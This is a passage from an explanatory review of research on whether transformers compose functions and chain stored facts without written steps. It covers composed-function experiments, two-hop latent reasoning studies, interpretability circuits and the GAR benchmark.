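where $\theta$ is the rotation per position. The score is highest exactly $s$ places back. But a cosine repeats, and the longer the text, the more likely it is that some other position comes almost full circle and scores nearly as well. The gap between the best and second-best score is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$. A head that follows letters can instead give each letter its own direction, separated by an angle $\omega$. Its gap is at most $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$, which shrinks slowly if $\theta$ is small.

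With angles taken from the trained models, the limit for numbers falls from 0.07 at 17 tokens to 0.002 at 100, while the limit for letters falls only from 0.26 to 0.13. The analysis fits the general pattern, but the limit for letters reaches zero at about 290 tokens, where the trained model still worked well. The model must therefore do something more robust than this simple construction.

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions to three large models with reasoning turned off. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

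| Length of the list | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Claude Sonnet 3.7, number | Claude Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87 | 98 | 56 | 95 | 34 | 89 |
| 32 | 45 | 99 | 23 | 96 | 15 | 88 |
| 100 | 8 | 85 | 7 | 66 | 6 | 86 |
| 300 | 6 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 5 | 80 |

The choice of models favours the letter task, because Urrutia and colleagues only included models that scored at least 85% on it at length 16 and set no such requirement for the number task. However, GPT 5.4 did well on both tasks at that length, and its accuracy still fell much faster on numbers as lists grew. Longer lists also allow larger numbers, so these models may have had to count further as well as ignore more text. All three models also lost accuracy on the longest letter lists, even though a single match was enough to find the answer.

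## Composed functions and unseen combinations

The chains so far mostly repeat one operation, a lookup. A prompt can also name a different function for each step and then give an input. Suppose that F exchanges the letters a and b, and G exchanges b and c. For the prompt

`F G a b c`

the model has to apply F first, which gives `b a c`, and then G, which gives `c a b`. In the opposite order, the answer would be `b c a`. The researcher trains the model on some combinations of functions and tests it on others. A model that has seen F and G only in other combinations and still gets this one right may have learned each function separately.

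In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on a larger version of this task. Their usual prompt listed five functions and then six data tokens from a vocabulary of ten. Most functions were bijections like F and G, which replace each token according to a fixed one-to-one table. Some experiments also used permutations, which rearrange the six tokens.

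### Counting the combinations

Each of the five slots had four functions of its own and could also hold the identity, which changes nothing. That gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations, which Ramesh and colleagues call in-order because every function stays in its own slot. If any of the 20 functions or the identity can go in any slot, there are $21^5 = 4{,}084{,}101$. (Some of these differ only in where the identity stands, which leaves 3,368,421 different sequences of functions.)

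Models trained on roughly 30 to 100 in-order combinations were almost perfect across all 3,125. A model that memorised 100 combinations, 3.2% of the total, and guessed on the rest would get only about 13% of output tokens right, since a guess among ten tokens is right 10% of the time. Tables for the 21 individual functions need 210 entries, whereas a separate table for every combination would need 31,250, of which 100 training combinations supply only 1,000.

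### Writing out each step

In the step-by-step format, these models wrote the output of each function before applying the next. In the small example, a model would write `b a c` and then `c a b`, whereas in the direct format it would write only `c a b`.

One layer is enough for the step-by-step format. Ramesh and colleagues describe a one-layer transformer in which attention brings the current function's symbol to the token it applies to, and the MLP looks up the result for that pair. The model then runs again for the next function. In a trained one-layer model, attention went to the current function symbol and the current data token. In deeper models, the correct output became readable mainly after the MLPs in the last few layers. These observations fit the proposed mechanism, but the researchers did not confirm it by ablating or patching components.

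When the model writes out its steps, the text holds the intermediate result, so each pass through the network has to apply only one function. A good score on new combinations therefore suggests that the model has learned reusable functions, but it does not show that the model can compose them internally. Extra depth did not help here either. With 50 training combinations, accuracy fell in the deepest models, probably because they were harder to train.

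### Giving only the final answer

In the direct format, a 12-layer transformer failed on new combinations of five bijections even after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 possible combinations. With only two bijections and 25 choices for each, it trained on 500 of the 625 and still failed on the other 125.

The training data contained enough information to work out the missing answers. Write $GF$ for applying F and then G. If a model knows the final outputs for three combinations of two first functions and two second functions, the fourth follows:

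$$G_2F_2 = (G_2F_1)\,(G_1F_1)^{-1}\,(G_1F_2)$$

Ramesh and colleagues also prove that a transformer with one layer per function can solve the direct task. They suggest that training instead produces weights that memorise the combinations in the training data.

Their other explanation is that a model needs F in an earlier layer than G to apply F and then G in a single pass. For the opposite order, it needs another copy of at least one of them. They roughly estimate that a direct model therefore needs about five times as many training combinations when there are five steps. But this cannot explain the failures above, because every function had a fixed slot, so one copy of each would have been enough.

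The direct format did work for pairs of one permutation and one bijection. With 25 of each, training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for a model with at least two or three layers to generalise to the rest. A permutation moves tokens and a bijection replaces them, so applying them in either order gives the same result. This is a weak test of dependent steps because each operation can be computed without the other's output.

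### Which combinations the model trains on

Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on prompts in which at least four of the five slots held the identity function, so it saw all 20 functions but never two together. It did not generalise to longer combinations, even when the intermediate steps were written out. Training on combinations of exactly two functions was not enough either. Models handled most in-order combinations only when the training examples combined at least three functions.

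Models trained only on in-order combinations failed when functions appeared in unfamiliar slots. Adding 100 out-of-order combinations helped, but accuracy still fell as more functions moved out of their usual slots. No training mix in this comparison led to full generalisation across the roughly four million combinations.

Average accuracy can also hide failure on short combinations. Of the 3,125 in-order combinations, 2,304 contain four or five functions other than the identity, while only 21 contain one or none. A model trained on 50 random combinations did poorly on the short ones, but this barely lowered its average accuracy.

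Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, consider tasks made of $T$ steps with $D$ possible operations at each. They show that, in theory, training on a number of tasks proportional to $D$, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalise to all $D^T$. Their transformers achieved this on a parity task with worked examples and written steps. The experiments with functions in unfamiliar slots show that the choice of training combinations matters as well as their number.

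The architecture also matters. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, on 50 combinations with written steps. Several got nearly everything right on those combinations, but none scored above 29% on new ones. However, all the LSTMs used the same learning rate, a setting that greatly affected how recurrent models performed on associative recall. The result therefore doesn't show that LSTMs can't learn the task.

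### When a new combination is not a new function

Two different lists of functions can have the same effect. For a model trained on "F, G, identity", the list "F, identity, G" is a new prompt for the same function. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call this composition equivalence in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* and argue that it accounts for most of the apparent success of direct models.

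The main models were three-layer transformers, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole output was right. On new combinations of two to six bijections, models that answered directly scored 0%. Adding identity functions to the prompts made their scores nearly perfect. Models that worked step by step did well with or without the identity functions. Twelve-layer models followed the same general pattern, so the main models' small size does not seem to explain the failure.

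Pruthi and colleagues also tested text operations, such as sorting letters, keeping only the vowels or returning the most frequent letter. Different combinations of these operations often give the same output on some inputs but not others. They grouped combinations whose outputs matched on at least a certain share of inputs, then either kept each group entirely in training or testing, or split each group between the two. The table gives the accuracy of direct models on combinations of six operations.

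| Share of inputs on which outputs must match | Test groups absent from training | Test groups also in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

The 95% rule allowed a test combination to match a training combination on up to 95% of inputs, and models scored 84% on supposedly new functions. Accuracy fell to 4% when the researchers also removed the weaker matches.

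Equivalence can also mislead when a model writes out its steps. On the text operations, step-by-step models sometimes wrote a wrong intermediate output and then the right final answer, so researchers need to score the intermediate outputs too.

Pruthi and colleagues think that the 2023 direct models scored above zero partly because the reported averages included training combinations. A model that memorised 2,000 of the 3,125 combinations and guessed on the rest would get about 68% of output tokens right. They also attribute the scores to the identity functions in the prompts. This explanation seems less likely for the in-order test, where an identity function could not move without displacing another function from its slot.

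They conclude that direct models fail on combinations that produce a new overall function. The pairs of permutations and bijections are an exception, because a direct model generalised after training on 250 of the 625 pairs, even though every pair is a different function. The conclusion fits the bijection experiments better, where each function acts on the output of the one before.

The same problem may affect tests of larger models. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the output of programs. The model improved much more when the training set contained other programs for the same task. The researchers could not control for every other similarity between those programs, so equivalence may explain only part of the gain.

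### A circuit that reroutes tokens

In the experiments above, models learned what each function symbol meant during training. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, published in *PLOS One*, studied a task in which the prompt defines the functions by example:

`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

The last part shows that S gives the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer for `A S B` is `blue red blue`.

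Their transformer had a two-layer encoder to read the prompt and a two-layer decoder to write the answer, with eight heads per layer. After training on 10,000 prompts, it answered 94% of 2,000 held-out prompts correctly. Each held-out prompt had a new set of definitions, but the individual definitions could be familiar. With two arguments and outputs of two to five colours, there are at most $4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60$ patterns, so the model had almost certainly seen all of them in training. The combinations of patterns, symbols and colours were new.

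The circuit works in three steps:

1. In the worked example, each output colour picks up the position of its symbol on the left. Pink belongs to D, which is third, and blue belongs to B, which is first, so the pattern becomes "third, first, third".
2. Each colour also picks up the position of its symbol in the question. Red belongs to A, which is first, and blue belongs to B, which is third.
3. The decoder goes through the pattern and writes the colour with the matching position: blue, red, blue.

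The head that writes the answer gets the position from the worked example through its query and the position in the question through its keys, so it relies on both query and key composition.

Tang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the answer. They first identified the decoder head that contributed most to the correct token's logit. To find what supplied its keys, they used path patching to replace the contributions of every earlier encoder head except one with averages, and checked whether the output head still attended to the right colour. This did not work for the queries, which needed information from two heads at once, so for those they removed one head at a time. Removing single heads can miss a head, however, if another one supplies the same information.

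They then swapped the position information for A and B on the key side and left the queries unchanged. As predicted, the output head shifted its attention from the correct colour to the other one. Randomly shuffling the positions did not produce this consistent switch. The swap reduced the model's accuracy only from 94% to 76%, and removing any single head did little harm, because other heads did similar work. The intervention supports the proposed circuit but also shows that the model has other ways to reach the answer.

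The circuit copies a pattern of positions from the example and fills it with new colours, so it can produce the answer without representing what S means. Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the function from the model's activations, and these did no better than chance, though a linear classifier could miss information stored in another form.

This mechanism is narrower than the accuracy on held-out prompts suggests. When the researchers moved the function symbol to the front, as in `S A B`, performance fell to chance. The model had learned to expect the symbol in second place, which the held-out prompts could not reveal because they all used the same layout. A high score on unseen combinations can rule out memorisation of those combinations, but the model may still depend on something that never varied in training. To detect this, researchers have to change the layout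 as well as the combination.

Tang and colleagues found nearly the same circuit in a second model. This model had three encoder and three decoder layers, handled functions of up to five arguments, and reached 96% accuracy. Both models were small, and the task did not include functions nested inside other functions. Tang and colleagues leave open whether large language models use similar circuits.

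Other small transformers do reuse a component that computes a function. *Assign and Add* (2026) combines variable assignment with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around after a fixed maximum. The models generalised to unseen combinations of variables and numbers, and used the same MLP to add the numbers whether the prompt gave them directly or through variables. Addition requires computing a number that may not be in the prompt, whereas the colour task only requires putting colours from the prompt in the right order.

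## Two-hop questions over facts stored in the weights

When a prompt names the functions F and G, the model has to recall from its weights what each function does. Many ordinary questions require a model to recall facts in the same way. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", it has to recall that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse, since the prompt contains neither fact. John Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that connects the two facts.

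A fact stored in the weights is available only in the layers that hold it, whereas attention heads in any layer could look up a fact in the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites earlier evidence that transformers store facts mostly in the MLPs of a few neighbouring layers. A model that answers directly therefore needs the second step in a later layer than the first, as with composed functions. If the model works out "John Lennon" at layer 20 but the fact about his spouse is stored in layer 10, it can't use that fact unless it writes the name down first.

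But the order of the layers can't explain a complete failure. If each fact had one copy at a random depth, the two would be in the right order about half the time. If each had two copies, the order would be wrong only when both copies of the second fact came before both copies of the first, which happens in one arrangement in six.

### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a two-hop question may only mean that the model doesn't know one of the facts. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, therefore looked at questions where the model knows both. The compositionality gap is the share of those questions that it still gets wrong:

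$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both single questions right, combined question wrong}}{\text{both single questions right}}$$

Suppose a model gets 1,000 two-hop questions and can answer both single questions for 800 of them. If it answers 480 of those 800 combined questions correctly, the gap is 320/800 = 40%. A larger model might know both facts for 900 questions and combine them correctly for 540. It gives more right answers, but its gap is still 360/900 = 40%. Press and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the GPT-3 models, whose recall of single facts improved faster than their two-hop answers as they grew. (Tests on relational tasks use a different version of the gap.)

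A small gap doesn't prove that a model combines facts, since it may have learned the answer directly. The 2023 test asked questions about celebrities, such as what the capital of a person's birth country is. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) searched a public training corpus for documents that contained both the celebrity and the answer, and found at least one for 85% of the questions, including all 468 about capitals. A right answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of two steps, although such a document doesn't show that the model took the shortcut.

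### A circuit that forms long after memorisation

Researchers can rule out this shortcut by choosing every fact in the training data. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,000 invented entities with 20 random facts each, or 40,000 facts in total. For a single fact, the model is given the subject and relation and has to predict the object. In the paper's illustration, which uses real names, "Barack, wife" leads to "Michelle", and "Michelle, born in" leads to "1964". The two-hop version is "Barack, wife, born in", and the model has to answer "1964" without being given the name Michelle.

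Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 40,000 single facts but left 5% of them out of the two-hop training examples. They built roughly 274,000 of these examples from the other 38,000 facts, or about 7.2 per fact. They could then test the model on new combinations of those 38,000 facts and on combinations of the 2,000 it had seen only singly.

An eight-layer GPT-2-style model fitted more than 99% of its training examples after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. Accuracy on combinations of the reserved facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

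More two-hop examples per fact made the model generalise sooner. With 18 per fact, it reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. This is a weaker test, because 18 examples per fact cover about 95% of all possible combinations. Neither increasing the total amount of data at a fixed ratio of examples to facts nor using a larger model had this effect.

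To find the mechanism, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and activation patching. They found two stages in the trained model:

1. By layer 5, the position of "wife" holds the bridge entity, Michelle. The position of "born in" still holds only that relation.
2. In the layers above, the last position combines the two and retrieves 1964.

Patching also showed when the model began to use the first stage. Replacing the activation at "wife" in layer 5 had little effect on the answer at first, but the effect grew strongly during grokking. The logit lens could decode the bridge entity at that position throughout this period, so the intermediate result was present before the model relied on it. The logit lens alone would have suggested a two-step mechanism too early.

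Wang and colleagues explain the late change by how much each method has to store. Memorising the training data means storing about 40,000 single facts and 274,000 combinations. The two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each single fact, or about 80,000 in all, with one copy in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favours the method that stores less, and a stronger penalty did make the change come sooner.

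The same account explains the failure on the reserved facts. Training leads the model to copy a fact into the upper layers only if the fact occurs as the second hop of some example, and the reserved facts never did. Wang and colleagues found that the first hop had worked in these cases, since layer 5 held the right bridge entity and relation. The second hop failed because the upper layers did not store the fact it needed.

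A second task supports this explanation. The model had to compare two entities, for example by age. This also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the model performed both in the lower layers and needed only one copy of each fact. After long training, it succeeded on reserved facts too. Wang and colleagues also found that sharing weights between layers improved two-hop accuracy on reserved facts, as expected if one copy of a fact can then serve both hops.

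### Which facts the model has seen in combination

The facts in that experiment were strings of three or four tokens. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí et al., 2026) instead used short biographies of 100,000 invented people, written in ordinary English. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, as well as a friend and an enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of someone's friend.

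Karmim and colleagues divided the people into two groups whose members had friends and enemies only within their own group. Both groups had biographies in the training data, but only the first also appeared in two-hop text. Some of this text named the friend and some left the name out. It was written either as sentences or as subject-relation-object triples. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested them on the rest of that group and on the second group. The table gives the results for GPT-2 small, in percent.

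| Extra training text about the first group | First group, one hop | First group, two hops | Second group, one hop | Second group, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Two-hop sentences that name the friend | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Two-hop sentences without the name | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Two-hop triples without the name | 96 | 71 | 40 | 1 |
| All four kinds of two-hop text | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

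Text that named the friend did not help by itself, perhaps because the model could predict the birthday from the name next to it. Text that left out the name helped, but only for people who had appeared in such text.

Some of the models had partly forgotten the second group's single facts. With two-hop triples, for example, GPT-2 small recalled only 40% of them. But a Llama-style model of similar size recalled 99% after the same training and still got only 1% of the two-hop questions right, so forgetting can't be the main reason.

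The good scores for the first group don't establish that the models use a two-step mechanism either. Pretraining included two-hop statements about these people, and Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method. They leave open whether related facts that occur together in long natural documents would have the same effect as the text they added.

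The limit seems to apply mainly to the second fact. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026), Ye and colleagues (2025) found that models could handle a first fact they had never seen in combination, but needed to have seen the second fact in the second position. We would expect this from the circuit Wang and colleagues described, since its lower layers hold every fact and its upper layers hold only the facts that training required them to hold.

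Venuto and Venuto used this to design a remedy for a GPT-2-like model on the same kind of task. In "Barack, wife, born in", the second relation is the third token. In the single fact "Michelle, born in", it is the second. They added another version of every single fact with a meaningless placeholder in front:

`_ Michelle born-in`

"Born in" is now in the same position as in a two-hop question, and Michelle is where the circuit would hold the bridge entity. The model was trained on no two-hop examples with the reserved facts, but its accuracy on combinations of those facts rose from near zero to perfect.

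Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the new training data. When only the reserved facts had the placeholder version, the model failed on their combinations, so a familiar position was not enough. Without any two-hop examples, it failed on the familiar facts as well. When only some of the reserved facts had the placeholder version, it partly succeeded. They suggest that the familiar facts connect the new format to the two-hop examples, and that the model can then apply the same computation to the reserved facts.

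These results come from a small set of 200 entities and 20 relations. With the original 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on reserved facts began to rise later and didn't reach 100% before training ended. Still, the experiment shows that the standard architecture can succeed if its training data present the facts in the right way.

Running the same layers twice, another possible remedy, may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested models on questions whose bridge entities appeared in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer, a looped transformer and an existing looped design called DiscoLoop answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built three looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the same form in which a name in the prompt enters the model. Two of the three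 answered these questions almost perfectly after training that scored only the final answer.

Language models train on every token, however, and when the new design was trained this way, its accuracy rose and then fell. The model could still recall both facts, and Zhang and Chen trace the decline to the second hop. So a model can learn the method and then lose it with further training.

### Invented facts in large pretrained models

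Small models trained on artificial facts may behave differently from models pretrained on much of the web. Balesni and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four pretrained models on invented facts: GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o-mini, and the instruction-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. A typical pair was "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. Because the facts were invented, the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" couldn't have appeared in the models' pretraining data.

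There were 693 such pairs, with 30 wordings of each question. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the two-hop question, both with written steps and with a direct answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, in separate documents. The test consisted of two-hop questions about these 243 pairs.

The models recalled the single facts and did well when they wrote out their steps, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could also measure the two open models' loss on the correct answers, which was about the same as on answers taken at random from other questions. Accuracy can miss an improvement too small to make the right answer the most likely one, but the loss would have shown it.

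They also tested whether the facts were in the wrong layers. In Llama 3 8B, they trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, keeping the other layers fixed. The accuracy of direct answers stayed near chance. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for holding the bridge entity in layer 10. It learned to do so on the training questions but not on new ones, so the experiment leaves open whether a readable bridge entity would have been enough.

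Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it receives "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The output and input representations may differ too much for the second lookup to use the result of the first. The researchers didn't test this directly, but it fits the success of Zhang and Chen's models, which turn the bridge entity back into an input.

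Llama 3 8B did give some correct direct answers when both facts of a pair had been in the same training document. It also gave some without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts among those of ten other pairs. The same-document result may not reflect composition, because a document that reads "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing" also trains the model to expect "Showing" some way after "Russ". Balesni and colleagues point out this possible shortcut.

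A mixture of invented and real facts gives a stronger test. For example, researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created that person's favourite language. The model had to rely on its earlier knowledge that Martin Odersky created Scala, and no document could have linked the fictional person to him. Across 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question, the model knew more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly.

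If the model was right only when it knew both facts, it combined them on roughly 0.20/(0.99 × 0.65) = 31% of the questions where it could have. It failed to combine them on the other 69% or so, but this is still good evidence that a pretrained model can take two steps without writing them down.

Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it. The asymmetry in the small models suggests one possible reason. A real fact about Scala probably appeared in many pretraining contexts, including some that described the language without naming it, so the later layers may already store it. The new fact about the person then only has to work as a first hop, whereas in the fully invented pairs the second fact was new as well.

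The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), reported the failure on separate documents and drew a much stronger conclusion, that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without written steps. It supported this with tests of nine models on real facts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got no direct answers right in about half of the question categories.

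The final version kept the negative result, added the experiment with mixed facts and dropped "curse" from its title. It concluded that language models can do two-hop reasoning without written steps, but warned that tests on real facts can overstate this ability and that fine-tuning on invented facts can understate it.

### The two hops and model size

Tests on real facts can also examine the two hops separately. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, testing three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

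The first-hop test used the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" to measure how strongly the model favoured the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. It compared this score with the score for the same token when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller", or another relation, such as "plagiarist" instead of "singer". If the model had worked out who the singer was, the original prompt should give the higher score.

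For the second hop, they took the activation $x$ at the same place and moved it slightly in the direction that most increased this score:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha \, \nabla_x\, \text{recall}(x)$$

They checked whether a small increase in $\alpha$ made the model's predictions more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If the model uses the bridge entity to recall the mother, strengthening the entity should bring the two sets of predictions closer. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each test succeeded at its best layer, where chance is 50%.

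| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation replaced | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 64 | 65 | 61 |

The first hop improved with model size, but the second did not. This could explain why the compositionality gap had not shrunk in GPT-3, since a larger model might find the bridge entity more often without making better use of it. However, the second-hop test measures the direction of a small change, not whether the answer is right. It also covers only one layer and one position, so it would miss a second hop spread over several layers or positions.

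*Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that models first resolve the bridge entity at the end of its description and then pass it to the last position, where they complete the second hop. In the paper's experiments, moving a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of previously wrong answers. This is causal evidence that some models resolve the bridge entity too late to use the layers that hold the second fact.

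In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues tried to exclude shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed cases where a model answered correctly without the subject, since it might have guessed. Their set has 7,232 questions, and they tested 41 models with 2 billion parameters or more.

The best models' accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. When the bridge entity was a country and the model knew both facts, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. When it was a year, as in "The winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in this person's birth year was", they answered 5.7% and 6.7% correctly. Yang and colleagues think that models may have seen facts about countries together more often.

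GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly when answering directly and 92.8% when writing out the steps. The direct score is low mostly because about 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge entity. The same model would have averaged much higher on a set with more countries as bridge entities. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones of the same family when answering directly, but the improvement was much greater with written steps.

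The follow-up also examined OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data are available in order, so researchers can confirm that a subject and an answer never appeared in the same training sequence. For 110 two-hop questions, the model recalled both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it learned the single facts before it began to answer the two-hop question. The number is small, but these answers are hard to explain by memorisation.

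More recent models seem to do better. Ryan Greenblatt tested direct answers to questions that chain together real facts. He found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Adding a third hop reduced Gemini's score by a little under half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. His questions differ from those of Yang and colleagues, so the increase from 8% to 60% doesn't measure progress between models. But a score of 34% on three-hop questions would be surprising if the architecture imposed a fixed limit at the second hop.

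*Think Fast* (2026) reports that the best of the even newer models can reliably follow data over five or six hops without written reasoning. Its lookup task seems to provide the data in the prompt, so the result gives little information about facts stored in the weights.

Lookup in the prompt isn't always easy for smaller models, either. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens scored only about 50% on a task that required following a link and then retrieving a birth year. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over other models.

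### Correct answers with and without a visible bridge entity

Khandelwal and Pavlick could read the intermediate result in Llama 3 3B on some tasks but not on others, even when the model answered correctly. They measured the best rank that the intermediate result reached at any layer, among all the words in the vocabulary. In 82% of the examples, this rank was either in the top two or outside the top ten. The model thus seems to use two fairly distinct methods rather than a continuous mixture of them.

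Khandelwal and Pavlick also found that, for some tasks, a single fixed shift leads from the vector of the input, such as a film, close to the vector of the answer, such as the director's birth year. The better such a shift worked for a task, the less often the intermediate result was visible ($r^2 = 0.65$ across twelve tasks). Such a direct link would let the model skip the bridge entity, but the correlation doesn't prove that it does.

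They also measured the compositionality gap in a wider set of models, on four tasks with 100 examples each. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion.

This is a clearer improvement than the GPT-3 models showed, but only two of the four tasks are about facts. The other two are arithmetic and the translation of antonyms. Khandelwal and Pavlick also didn't remove questions whose answers the models might have memorised. A smaller gap could therefore mean that the larger model combines facts more often or that it has learned more of the answers directly.

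## Generalized Associative Recall in large language models

*Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (Ni, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Generalized Associative Recall (GAR), a benchmark designed to be hard enough to cause errors in large models and simple enough to study one attention head at a time. Standard associative recall is easy to trace inside a model, but even the smallest GPT-2 solves it, so it can't be used to find where a large model fails. Large models do fail on long chains of steps, but when most answers are wrong there is little successful computation to trace. GAR tasks combine a lookup in the prompt with facts from the model's weights. Ni, Xiao and colleagues consider this harder than two-hop questions about stored facts, which require two recalls in a row but no search among distractors.

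### Building an item

A small example is

`John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of`

The answer is "animal". The model has to find the earlier mention of Mary, retrieve "dog" as what she has, and classify a dog as an animal.

The four words that matter here are the last "Mary" (the query), the first "Mary" (the key), "dog" (the value) and "animal" (the answer). The query and the key are the same name, the key and the value are the subject and object of one sentence, the answer is a category that includes the value, and the answer belongs to the same sentence as the query. Ni and colleagues call this closed chain of relations a relational loop and argue that it makes the answer predictable. If the prompt never mentioned what Mary has, the loop would be broken and the model could only guess.

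The relations from query to key and from value to answer determine how hard the item is. In plain associative recall, both relations are "same". If either relation is different, the model also needs knowledge about the words.

| Query to key | Value to answer | Last sentence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | So Mary has a | dog |
| Same | Other | So Mary has a kind of | animal |
| Other | Same | So the girl has a | dog |
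| Other | Other | So the girl has a kind of | animal |

The last version needs two stored facts, that Mary is a girl's name and that a dog is an animal, as well as the fact in the prompt that connects them.

A program generates the items from seven sets of relations: people's genders, kinds of things, uses of things, synonyms and antonyms, the occupations of famous people, the countries of cities, and the countries of landmarks. It chooses words that complete the loop, adds distractor pairs (usually two), shuffles the pairs, and fills in a sentence template.

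### Negation and yes/no questions

The negated version of the example ends with "So Mary doesn't have a kind of", and the answer is "fruit". The model has to rule out Mary's pair and use John's. Ni and colleagues took the idea from indirect object identification, a well-known interpretability task in which John and Mary go to a store, Mary gives someone a drink, and the model has to name John. The negated items assume that nothing exists outside the prompt. Strictly speaking, Mary doesn't have a vehicle either, but the benchmark accepts only "fruit".

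Any completion can also become a yes/no question. The model should answer "Yes" to "So Mary has a kind of animal?" and "No" to the same question with "fruit" in place of "animal". The "No" questions correspond to the negated completions but leave out "doesn't", so the model never has to interpret a negated sentence.

Two more variations change only the word order. The prompt may state that the apple is owned by John, or the last sentence may ask who has a kind of animal. Together, these choices give 384 tasks, half of them completions and half yes/no questions. With 8 examples for each completion task and 16 for each yes/no task, the benchmark has 4,608 examples.

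Every prompt also contains one solved example. If the answer requires a relation other than "same", the prompt begins with a shuffled list of possible answers, such as four countries. Ni and colleagues added these aids because they improved the models' scores.

### Scores of ten models

The table shows average accuracy in percent. The Vicuna models are Llama models fine-tuned on conversations, and Yi-34B is an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI.

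| Model | Completions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 33 | 49 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41 | 52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 42 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44 | 52 |
| Vicuna-13B | 46 | 55 |
| Vicuna-33B | 52 | 62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 60 |
| Yi-34B | 52 | 63 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 66 | 77 |

GPT-4's overall score of 71.5% is the average of its two results. All ten models date from 2023 or early 2024 ("GPT-4" is the Turbo version of April 2024), so the table doesn't show how current models would do.

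Ni and colleagues conclude that completions are harder than yes/no questions. But a guess is right half the time on a yes/no question and only about a third of the time among three candidates. If a model solves a share $s$ of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is $a = s + (1-s)g$, where $g$ is the success rate of guessing, and therefore

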